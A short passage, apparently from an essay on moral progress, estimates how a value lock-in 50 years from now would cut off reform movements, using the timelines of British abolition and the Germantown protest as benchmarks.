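Lock-in would be most likely to preserve practices that few people oppose today. If it came 50 years from now, a campaign that had just founded its first national committee would finish a year too late on the British timetable. A cause at the stage of the Germantown protest would finish a century too late, or 11 years too late if it reached the committee stage ten times faster.
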